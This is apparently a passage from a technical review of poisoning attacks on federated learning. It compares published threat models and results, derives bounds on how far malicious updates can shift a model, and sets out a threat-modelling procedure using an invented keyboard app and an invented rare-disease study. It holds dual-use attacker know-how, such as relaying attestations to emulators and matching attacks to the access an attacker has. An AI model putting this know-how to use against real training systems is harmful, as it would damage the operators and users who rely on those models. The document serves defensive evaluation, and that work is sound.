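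The accuracies without an attack differ too. For Purchase, the introduction gives 85.4% and the description of the experiments gives 81.2%, so the introduction's figures probably come from a different set of runs. The figures in the results section fit the described set-up better, but it would be better to cite the range of 2 to 10 points.

With so few malicious updates, chance alone could cause large differences between runs. On FEMNIST at f = 0.01%, for example, the first malicious update has a 22% chance of arriving in the first 50 rounds, when the model has learned little. The paper doesn't report how many runs each figure averages.

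#### A fraction of a client

On CIFAR-10 and Purchase, 0.01% of clients is less than one client, and the paper doesn't explain how it simulated this. If each selected client had a 0.01% chance of being malicious, the first malicious update on CIFAR-10 would arrive after about 400 rounds on average. If the number of malicious clients was rounded up to one, the share was actually 0.1%, and the first malicious update would arrive after about 40 rounds. The loss of 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 is therefore hard to interpret. Only FEMNIST had enough clients to represent 0.01% reasonably well, with three malicious clients among 34,000.

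#### Measuring the highest accuracy

The largest problem is that Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. They also say that, under plain averaging, model poisoning prevents any further learning as soon as the server selects a single compromised client. In the FEMNIST setting, the server would select at least one in about 92% of runs. If they are right about the effect, the final model in those runs would be useless, even though an earlier version was only a few points less accurate than normal.

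The highest accuracy is still meaningful for an operator who regularly saves and tests the model, because the operator can go back to the best version. An enormous update is also easy to notice. But the highest accuracy doesn't establish the paper's claim that training "converges with high accuracy".

Going back to a saved model also becomes less useful as the server selects more clients per round. With f = 0.01%, a server that selects 50 clients per round picks a malicious one about once every 200 rounds. With 5,000 clients per round, which the paper mentions as the upper end for production systems, this happens about once every 2.5 rounds. An operator who used plain averaging without checking updates would then make almost no progress between attacks. The case for plain averaging therefore depends heavily on the small number of clients per round in these experiments.

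### Why norm bounding works at low shares

If all clients have equal weight and the server's learning rate is 1, m malicious updates of the maximum length τ can shift the average by at most mτ/n. Since m is fn on average, the expected shift S from malicious updates over T rounds is at most

$$S \le fT\tau$$

The number of clients per round, n, cancels out. This is consistent with tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues at f = 1%, where n made no noticeable difference except in model poisoning against plain averaging.

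The formula also shows how widely the published experiments differ. It covers only the direct effect of malicious updates and leaves out how honest clients respond in later rounds.

| Experiment | f | T | Largest expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST | 0.01% | 500 | 0.05τ |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, long test | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5τ |
| Xie and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with 60 fake clients | 4.8% | 10,000 | 480τ |
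| Xie and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with 240 fake clients | 16.7% | 10,000 | 1,670τ |

#### The 5,000-round test

Shejwalkar and colleagues ran a long test to see whether small shifts from malicious updates add up. They used the strongest model-poisoning attack against each aggregation rule and a malicious share of clients ten times their ceiling. With 50 clients per round, the server would receive about 250 malicious updates over the whole test. Accuracy kept rising under the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, and fell by less than 5 percentage points under norm bounding.

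They conclude that the attacks can't break these rules even over a long time. However, a loss just under 5 points would fall in the 3 to 7 point range they elsewhere call significant for a production system.

The test also predates PoisonedFL, which pushes each parameter in a fixed direction throughout training. Projected gradient ascent chooses its direction separately in each round, so its shifts may partly cancel out. Repeating the test with PoisonedFL at f = 0.1% would show more clearly whether norm bounding resists slow poisoning.

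#### The amount of data per client

In the main tests of data poisoning against plain averaging, each malicious client held 20,000 to 50,000 examples, roughly 500 to 1,000 times the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider no more than 100 times the average to be realistic. In a separate test, they varied the amount from 1 to 10,000 times the average, and larger amounts increased the damage only slightly. With realistic amounts of data and realistic shares of malicious clients, the attacks had a negligible effect on robust aggregation rules.

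The results for plain averaging are less clear. The paper says that 1,000 times the average amount of data has a negligible effect on FEMNIST for shares of up to 1%, but it reports the 5-point loss at a share of 0.1% with about the same amount of data. It also calls the effect of realistic amounts of data on plain averaging negligible in one place and "non-trivial and dataset dependent" in another.

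They advise limiting how much data each client may use. Since the server can't see the data, the client's software has to enforce the limit. The limit works against data poisoning, which leaves the software unmodified, but not against an attacker who writes the update directly.

They also varied the amount of data each honest client held by dividing the same dataset among more or fewer clients. On CIFAR-10, an average client had 10 images with 5,000 clients and 50 with 1,000. At f = 1%, larger honest datasets had no consistent effect. Under norm bounding on CIFAR-10, they reduced the damage, because honest updates improved while the attack did not. Under plain averaging, they increased the damage from model poisoning, perhaps because a better-trained model has more accuracy to lose.

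### Cao and Gong's objections

Cao and Gong's first objection concerned the worst case, in which the server selects a single compromised client near the end of training. The experiments on plain averaging can't answer this objection, because a collapse in the last round doesn't change the highest accuracy reached during training.

Norm bounding answers this objection. If each update's norm is limited to τ and a round averages 50 clients with equal weight, one malicious update can shift the model by at most τ/50 in any round. The objection remains valid for any system that averages updates without limiting their norm.

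The second objection is that an attacker can exceed the proposed ceilings by adding fake clients. Norm bounding doesn't solve this, since the possible shift still grows with f. In the tests described earlier, MPAF at f = 9.1% and PoisonedFL at f = 16.7% did serious damage despite norm bounding. An operator therefore has to keep f low by controlling who can register.

Cao and Gong also present their test of selection rates as evidence against Shejwalkar and colleagues, because selecting anywhere from 1% to 100% of clients per round made little difference to MPAF. But that test used the trimmed mean, and both papers found that the number of clients selected matters little under a robust rule. The two groups disagree about f, the share of clients the attacker controls. The main tests of MPAF used a share about 900 times the ceiling for model poisoning, so each paper's results can be correct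 for the share it assumes.

The point at which norm bounding fails is still uncertain. Shejwalkar and colleagues found little damage with 1% malicious clients over 500 to 1,000 rounds, while PoisonedFL broke norm bounding on CIFAR-10 with 4.8% over 10,000 rounds. By the formula above, 1% over 10,000 rounds could shift the model by up to 100τ, ten times as much as over 1,000. A threat model that relies on the results at 1% should therefore state how long training lasts.

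### A 2026 study with varying participation

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also argue that research overstates the danger of poisoning. They simulated 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, and the server selected 10 clients at random in each round. They used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, and ran 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for the others. The server used plain averaging without any defence.

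One study compared an idealised setting with a more practical one, in which clients had different data, slow devices did less training, and clients with poor connections could fail to deliver their updates. Attacks that worked almost everywhere in the idealised setting were less stable in the practical one and depended more on the dataset.

However, all the published results are for backdoor attacks. The software also includes untargeted attacks such as *A Little Is Enough*, the Fang attack and Min-Max, but the paper omits their results because they were incomplete. It therefore doesn't show how much an untargeted attack lowers accuracy, and can't settle the dispute over plain averaging. Its most relevant result is for a backdoor attack on the Purchase dataset, which made accuracy on ordinary inputs collapse at one of the tested shares of malicious clients.

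The practical setting is also far from production scale. The 1% to 10% share of malicious clients that Chen and colleagues call small is 100 to 1,000 times the ceiling for model poisoning. In a population of 100, even one malicious client takes part in about 50 of 500 rounds.

#### The calculations about participation

Chen and colleagues rightly criticise experiments that fix the number of malicious clients in every round. They calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten selected. The exact hypergeometric formula gives 69, so they probably used the binomial approximation.

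Their second calculation is more misleading. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001%, or 0.1^5. This is the chance that the server selects one particular client in five given consecutive rounds. An attacker with ten clients needs only one of them to be selected in each round, and the chance of that happening in all five rounds is about 13%.

#### Excluding large updates

Chen and colleagues also exclude attacks that scale up malicious updates, because scaling visibly lowers the model's accuracy. That reason makes sense for backdoor attacks, which are supposed to leave ordinary predictions intact, but lower accuracy is the goal of an untargeted attack. Scaling is the most effective attack on plain averaging, so a threat model that excludes it needs another reason, such as the server limiting the norm of each update.

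Their survey of federated learning software suggests that operators can't assume their platform provides robust aggregation. Of the 14 platforms they list, 11 offer no specific protection against poisoning. Nine of those 11 support differential privacy, which normally involves clipping updates, but an operator has to switch it on and ensure that a malicious client can't skip the clipping.

#### A better measure of accuracy

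For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues propose averaging the accuracy loss over the last 10% of rounds and reporting how much it varies. If a_t is the accuracy without the attack in round t, a′_t the accuracy with it, and R the number of rounds in that last tenth, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=T-R+1}^{T}(a_t-a'_t)$$

Suppose a FEMNIST model is 82% accurate until an attack reduces it to random guessing for the last five of 500 rounds. The measured loss in accuracy is zero if researchers compare the highest accuracies with and without the attack, and about 80 points if they compare the final ones. Averaging over the last 50 rounds gives a loss of about 8 points, because the attack affects only five of them. A study of late attacks should therefore report the final accuracy as well as an average.

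### Other attacks presented as practical

#### XFED with 50,000 clients

Mouri and colleagues tested XFED with 50,000 clients, and the server selected 500 of them (1%) in each round. They used the Purchase dataset and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. They report that XFED did more damage than the other attacks in almost all cases, except under FLTrust.

The population and the selection rate are realistic for cross-device learning, but 20% of the clients, or 10,000, were malicious. An average round therefore included 100 malicious clients, and a round without any was practically impossible. The aggregation rule received much the same mixture of updates as in a laboratory test with 100 clients. The result shows that XFED can work in a large population, but it does not show whether XFED works with few malicious clients.

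Mouri and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 30% on MNIST, and report that XFED did more damage than the other attacks in most settings. Every client took part in every round of that test, so with a 1% share, 1% of the updates in every round were malicious. If a random subset of clients were selected each round, many rounds would contain no malicious update.

#### BadSampler

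Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) propose *BadSampler*, an attack that uses only correctly labelled data. Training normally picks examples at random, so that each small batch roughly represents the whole dataset. The attacker instead repeatedly picks examples on which the model has a high loss, to make the model fit these examples well while losing what it learned from others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The update comes from genuine training, which makes it harder for a robust rule to detect.

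Liu and colleagues begin with the observation that even the order of the batches affects the result. For small steps, the model after one pass through the data is approximately

$$w_{\text{end}} \approx w-\eta\sum_j\nabla\ell_j(w)+\eta^2\sum_j\sum_{i<j}\nabla^2\ell_j(w)\,\nabla\ell_i(w)$$

Here w is the model at the start, ℓ_j is the loss on batch j, and η is the client's learning rate. Changing only the order of the batches affects only the second sum, which is multiplied by η², so the effect is small if the learning rate is small. Picking difficult examples more often also changes the first sum, which gives the attacker more influence.

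Liu and colleagues report an accuracy drop of 8.98% against FLTrust, but do not make clear whether this is in percentage points. They assume that the attacker controls up to 10% of clients and that 10% of clients take part in each round. They describe this share of malicious clients as consistent with production systems, although it is 100 times the 0.1% ceiling for data poisoning.

Comparing BadSampler with the ceiling for data poisoning is generous, because it needs more access than ordinary data poisoning. The attacker doesn't change the data, but has to modify the part of the training software that picks examples. Attestation of the app could detect this, and the effort needed to compromise each phone is closer to that of model poisoning. A 10% share of compromised clients is 1,000 times the 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning.

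### Comparison of the studies

The table gives one or two results from each study, and N includes fake clients. Losses are in percentage points unless labelled as relative. They are not strictly comparable, because the studies use different datasets and measures of accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Mozaffari and colleagues use the highest accuracy in any round. Cao and Gong use the final accuracy, and Mouri and colleagues average the accuracy over the last 10% of rounds.

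Even so, every loss above 10 points in the table comes from a study in which the attacker controlled at least 9% of clients. At 0.01%, the attacks did substantial damage only under plain averaging.

| Study and dataset | N | n | f | Attacker's knowledge | Aggregation rule | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 0.01% | Global model, rule, own clients' data | Average | 2 or 10 |
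| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 0.01% | Global model, rule, own clients' data | Norm bounding | At most 1 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 0.1% (data poisoning) | Rule, own clients' data | Average | 1.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, six datasets | 100 | 10 | 1% to 10% | Own clients' data and updates | Average | Backdoor results only |
| Cao and Gong, Purchase | 1,100 | 1,100 | 9.1% | Current global model | Trimmed mean | 32 |
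| Mozaffari and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,110 | 25 | 10% | Rule, one client's data | Multi-Krum | 35 |
| Xie and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,440 | 144 | 16.7% | Successive global models | Norm bounding | 55 |
| Fang and colleagues, MNIST | 100 | 100 | 20% | Rule, own clients' data | Trimmed mean | 13 |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, FEMNIST | 3,400 | 60 | 20% | Rule, own clients' data | Trimmed mean | 20 |
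| Huang and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 10 | 20% | Current global model | Trimmed mean | 73% (relative) |
| Mouri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 50 | 20% | All global models, one device's data | Trimmed mean | 51 |

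## Writing a threat model and checking it for contradictions

Most quantities in a threat model constrain each other. The cost of a client limits f. Together, f and n determine how often the server selects a malicious client, which in turn determines which global models the attacker sees and which attacks it can run. Working through the quantities in that order exposes most contradictions early.

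### The procedure

1. Describe the system. Give N, n and T, the selection method, the weight of each update, the conditions for registering a client, and whether the server can read single updates.
2. Say how the attacker gets its clients and what each one costs, including the cost of passing any checks.
3. Derive f by dividing the attacker's budget by that cost. Fake clients also enlarge the population.
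4. Calculate the expected m, the share of rounds with at least one malicious client, and the chance that m exceeds what the aggregation rule tolerates.
5. List what those clients learn: the current model, consecutive models, the rule and its settings, and any honest user's data.
6. Discard every attack that needs more than this. Run the others and keep the one that does the most damage.
7. Choose the defence and the measure of damage. The strongest attack depends on the defence, so a change here means repeating step 6.
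8. Vary the assumptions that rest on guesses, and report the value at which the conclusion changes.

The two deployments below are invented, as are their budgets and training lengths. Their probabilities follow from the selection formulas given earlier.

### An invented keyboard app with 10 million phones

A company trains a next-word model on 10 million phones. In each of 3,000 rounds, it selects n = 1,000 phones at random and gives every update equal weight. It requires phones to pass attestation, which excludes emulators and rooted phones. A program in trusted hardware clips each update to length τ before averaging. A competitor has $250,000 to spend on phones at $25 each.

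The competitor can buy 10,000 phones with this money. They pass attestation only if they run the genuine app, so the competitor can type false text into them but can't write its own updates. To do that, it could infect users' phones with malware that passes attestation. The price of such malware is hard to estimate, so this threat model caps infected phones at 0.01%, the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues propose, which is 1,000 phones. The competitor could also relay attestations from its own phones to emulators. If each phone can serve five emulators unnoticed, the competitor gets 50,000 fake clients.

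| Route | f | Expected m | Rounds with a malicious client | Rounds in which the attacker sees the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False text on 10,000 bought phones | 0.1% | 1 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Malware on 1,000 users' phones | 0.01% | 0.1 | 285 | 285 |
| 50,000 emulators with relayed attestations | 0.5% | 5 | 2,980 | 2,980 |

The bought phones leave only data poisoning with text prepared in advance, because the genuine app doesn't show the competitor the model.

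An attacker who relies on malware is limited to attacks that need only the current model and perhaps some data. Projected gradient ascent fits best, with each update scaled to exactly τ. MPAF is also possible. PoisonedFL is a poor fit because the malware would receive two consecutive models only about 27 times in 3,000 rounds. XFED doesn't fit because it needs many models on the same phone, and the server selects each phone an average of 0.3 times during training. The emulators receive nearly every model, which makes PoisonedFL possible.

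Clipping limits the total direct shift to fTτ, whichever attack the competitor chooses: 0.3τ with the malware, 3τ with the false text and 15τ with the emulators. In the long test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the limit was 5τ, and accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding. The malware and the false text stay below that limit, but the emulators could reach three times that limit.

#### Varying the assumptions

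The competitor can keep its phones on chargers all day. If honest phones are ready a fifth of the time, each bought phone is five times as likely as an honest one to enter a round, and the expected m rises from 1 to 5. Emulators can always claim to be ready, so their expected m rises from 5 to about 24 and their largest shift to 73τ. No published test covers that range, which lies between the 5τ at which norm bounding worked and the 480τ at which PoisonedFL defeated it on CIFAR-10. The app's safety therefore depends mainly on whether the company can detect relayed attestations.

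Weighting updates equally also matters, because clipping limits an update's length but not its weight. If the company weighted updates by the amount of data, the bought phones could each hold 100 times the average amount. If they were also kept ready all day, they would receive about a third of the total weight.

Researchers can't simulate 10 million phones, but they can draw m, the number of compromised phones in each round, from the binomial distribution with the intended compromised fraction f. They can also reduce n, the number of phones per round, from 1,000 to 50 without changing the largest possible shift. However, this cuts the share of rounds in which the malware receives the model from 9.5% to 0.5%, so tests of attacks that use past models need the real n.

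To measure the damage, the company should report the final accuracy and the average accuracy over the last tenth of training. It should also compare the attacked model with the one already on users' phones, because an A/B test would compare those two models.

### An invented study of a rare disease with 300 participants

In the second deployment, 300 patients train a diagnostic model. They join anonymously through Tor, anyone may register, and the organisers don't attest devices. The server selects n = 30 clients at random in each of 200 rounds.

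Compromising patients' phones is impractical, since malware spreading at random among a billion phones would have to infect about 3.3 million to reach one patient. Fake clients cost almost nothing because the attacker can emulate them on its own computer. Even at $1 each, the price Mozaffari and colleagues assume for hacked cameras and routers, 100 fake clients would cost $100.

Money therefore doesn't limit f. The only limit is how many registrations the organisers would believe, and they don't know how many people have the disease.

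| Fake clients | f | Expected m | Rounds in which the attacker sees the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.1 | 20 |
| 20 | 6.25% | 1.9 | 174 |
| 100 | 25% | 7.5 | 200 |
| 300 | 50% | 15 | 200 |

The 0.01% ceiling has no use here, because a single fake client already exceeds it 33 times over.

Suppose the attacker registers 100 clients. These clients share every model they receive, but they have no patient data and see no honest updates. Against plain averaging, one enormous update is enough to ruin the model. Against a robust rule, the attacker can use MPAF, PoisonedFL or, if the study uses images, DFA-R and DFA-G. PoisonedFL relies on small shifts adding up, so 200 rounds give it little time. The attacker can use the Fang attack and Min-Max only if they find public medical data or can reconstruct examples from early models.

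Robust aggregation rules have trouble with so many malicious clients. With n = 30, Krum tolerates at most 13. About 0.6% of rounds contain 14 or more, but the chance of at least one such round in 200 is 71%. A trimmed mean that discards eight values at each end discards too few in 32% of rounds. Both rules also need to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides, and patients who fear exposure have good reason to want secure aggregation. FLTrust and REFD need labelled reference data that the organisers may not have.

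Measuring the damage is also difficult. If the organisers test the model on participants held out of training, about a quarter of them will be fake and can report perfect results for a useless model. The organisers need test data from a source where the attacker can't add fake participants, such as a hospital.

#### Why the study is more exposed

Anonymity hides the patients from the attacker, but an attacker who registers fake clients doesn't need to find them. Because the study's population is small, 34 fake clients are enough to reach f = 10%. The keyboard app would require 1.1 million, which at five emulators per phone would take about 222,000 phones and $5.6 million.

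The organisers could lower f without attestation by having clinics hand each patient a one-time code. An attacker with five stolen codes would then control 1.6% of clients. Patients would lose some anonymity, because the clinics would know whom they had invited.

### Contradictions to look for

Each row of the table combines two assumptions that may look reasonable separately.

| Contradiction | How to spot it | How to resolve it |
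|---|---|---|
| The attacker can't see honest updates but knows their exact mean | For every symbol in the attack's formula, ask who computes it and from which data | Estimate the mean from the attacker's own clients and report how many supplied data |
| A "cross-device" experiment has 100 clients | Check the smallest possible f: one client is already 1% | Simulate more clients, or draw m at random with the intended f |
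| The server selects at random, but every round has the same malicious share | Look for a fixed m in the set-up or the code | Select from the whole population and report how many malicious updates arrived |
| Fake clients coexist with strict attestation | Ask what a fake client returns when the server requests an attestation | Drop the attestation, or include real phones in the cost |
| The defence reads single updates under secure aggregation | Check whether the server's formula contains any one client's update | Aggregate in trusted hardware, use proofs of length, or give up one of the two |
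| The attack needs successive models from a client the server rarely selects | Calculate the expected number of consecutive pairs, or nT/N for a single device | Use an attack that needs only the current model, or justify a larger f |

#### What "omniscient" attackers know

The first contradiction can be hard to spot because the word "omniscient" is used for two very different abilities. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, applies it to attacks in which malicious clients either eavesdrop on honest ones or collude with each other. Encryption prevents eavesdropping, but collusion requires only the attacker's own clients.

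Inner product manipulation, one of the attacks in the benchmark, shows the difference. It exploits robust rules that keep the aggregate close to the honest average without guaranteeing that it points the same way, as many do. Each malicious client adds up the honest updates, reverses the sign and multiplies the result by a factor ε. This requires every honest update from the current round, but colluding clients can only calculate the updates they would have sent if they were honest, so they can run an approximate version at best.

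Chen and colleagues add a practical objection to attacks that use honest clients' updates. Even an attacker who could read those updates would have to wait for the slowest honest client before writing its own update, and might then miss the deadline. Their software gives malicious clients each other's updates instead of honest ones.

However, the attacker can estimate an earlier round's mean from successive global models, so a reader should check which round the mean comes from.

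#### Defences that need more than the server has

A reader looking for conflicts between a defence and the server's access can start from *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), which sorts defences by whether the server knows the clients' updates and whether it holds a small dataset of its own. Krum, for example, needs the updates, and FLTrust needs the dataset.

The labels still need checking against the protocol. Khan and colleagues list Cronus among the defences in which the server doesn't know the updates. In Cronus, clients send their models' predictions on public data instead of model parameters. But the server has to see each client's predictions to filter them, and secure aggregation would hide them just as it would hide parameters.

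A defense can also contradict the threat model by needing data that the server doesn't keep. FedRecover repairs a model after an attack by estimating honest updates from stored information about earlier rounds. It therefore doesn't suit a server that reads individual updates but deletes them after each round, as Google's 2019 system did.

### Checking the threat model of *Fabricated Flips*

Most of the assumptions that Huang and colleagues make fit together. Encrypted channels hide honest updates, which the attack doesn't use. The attacker registers its own clients, so it has no honest user's data and generates images instead. It controls these clients' software, which gives it the global model and the number of classes. One party computes all the malicious updates, which is natural for fake clients. The attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule, and Huang and colleagues test the same two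 attacks against all four rules.

They use "cross-device" more loosely, to mean that anyone can join, but a population's size and openness are separate properties. The invented keyboard app, for example, is cross-device but closed to emulators unless relaying works. Their threat model fits open systems of any size.

They also say that the server sends the global model to all clients, although they assume that it selects only some of them each round. This hardly matters in their test, where 20 of the 100 clients are malicious and ten are selected each round. Even if only the selected clients received the model, the attacker would see about 90% of the models.

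Huang and colleagues make a smaller slip when they suggest that the attacker can estimate how many images to generate partly from the time other clients need for training. An attacker who can't watch the network sees at most how long a round lasts. The consequences are minor, since generating 20, 50 or 100 images gave similar results.

The weakest part of the threat model is the share of clients it assumes are malicious. The threat model allows up to 50%, but the tests cover 10% to 30%, and Huang and colleagues say they don't expect attackers to exceed 30%. They leave out shares below 10% because earlier work had found attacks ineffective at those levels. That work tested other attacks, so the share at which Huang and colleagues' attack stops working is unknown.

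#### What the 100-client test leaves unshown

A test with 100 clients is appropriate for some cross-device systems. With two malicious clients in an average round of ten, it resembles the rare-disease study that Huang and colleagues use to motivate their attack. In the invented version of that study, a quarter of the clients are fake and the attacker sees every model. The test therefore supports the claim that a small open study is vulnerable, although its images show clothes, common objects and house numbers rather than medical data.

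The test doesn't support a similar claim about a keyboard app. At f = 0.01% and n = 1,000, about 90% of rounds would contain no malicious client, compared with 9.5% in the test. DFA-R and DFA-G would still be possible. Their distance term uses the two most recent global models, which the attacker would rarely receive together, but the earlier model doesn't affect the resulting update. However, results at 20% don't show how much effect either attack would have at 0.01%. Repeating the test with m drawn at f = 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% would measure the effect at lower fractions.

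The models in the test were also weak. Huang and colleagues used a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and reached 50% accuracy without an attack, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues reached 86.6% on the same dataset. The test therefore doesn't show how a well-trained model would respond.

Their defence, REFD, is consistent with their assumptions, which include encrypted channels but not secure aggregation.

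### Where published guidance agrees and differs

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six recurring flaws in their experiments. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, a dataset on which models are hard to poison whatever the defence, and 40% used simplistic attacks. Both choices make a defence look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues also warn against relying on simple image datasets, citing an earlier finding that FedRecover did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10.

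Both groups also prefer federated averaging to FedSGD, an older alternative in which each client sends a single gradient computed on a sample of its data. FedSGD learns more slowly, so an attacker has more rounds in which to do damage. Chen and colleagues report that about 40% of earlier studies use it. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, seven of the eight model-poisoning attacks were originally FedSGD attacks. Anyone who includes one of them in a threat model for phones should retest it with federated averaging.

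Researchers disagree about how many clients the attacker controls and what it knows. By default, Khan and colleagues give it 20% of clients and full knowledge of honest updates, to keep their results comparable with earlier work. Chen and colleagues give it 1% to 10% of clients and no knowledge of honest updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues limit it to 0.1% or 0.01% of clients, though Shejwalkar is also one of the researchers behind the 20% default.

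Assuming that 20% of clients are malicious and that the attacker has full knowledge is a stress test for a defence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a large cross-device population limits the number of malicious clients. A claim about a particular deployment needs a share based on what it costs an attacker to control clients there. A share of 20% is therefore reasonable for the invented study but far too high for the keyboard app, while 0.01% is impossible in the study.

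Mozaffari and colleagues come closest to the procedure above, because they give a price for each attack they test. They also repeat every experiment with five random seeds and report the median and standard deviation, while *Fabricated Flips* reports the average of three runs.

The choice of defence to test against depends on the question being studied. Chen and colleagues recommend first measuring attacks under federated averaging with no robust aggregation rule. For an untargeted attack, this baseline is informative only if the attacker is allowed to scale its updates, but Chen and colleagues rule out scaling. An operator that clips updates for differential privacy should instead use norm bounding as the baseline.

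A shared benchmark makes attacks easier to compare but doesn't cover every threat model. Zhang and colleagues include seven attacks that poison data, some of which also poison the update, but they test all seven only as targeted or backdoor attacks. Even label flipping, which can lower accuracy on all inputs, appears only in its targeted form. Someone assessing the bought phones in the keyboard example would have to add an untargeted version.
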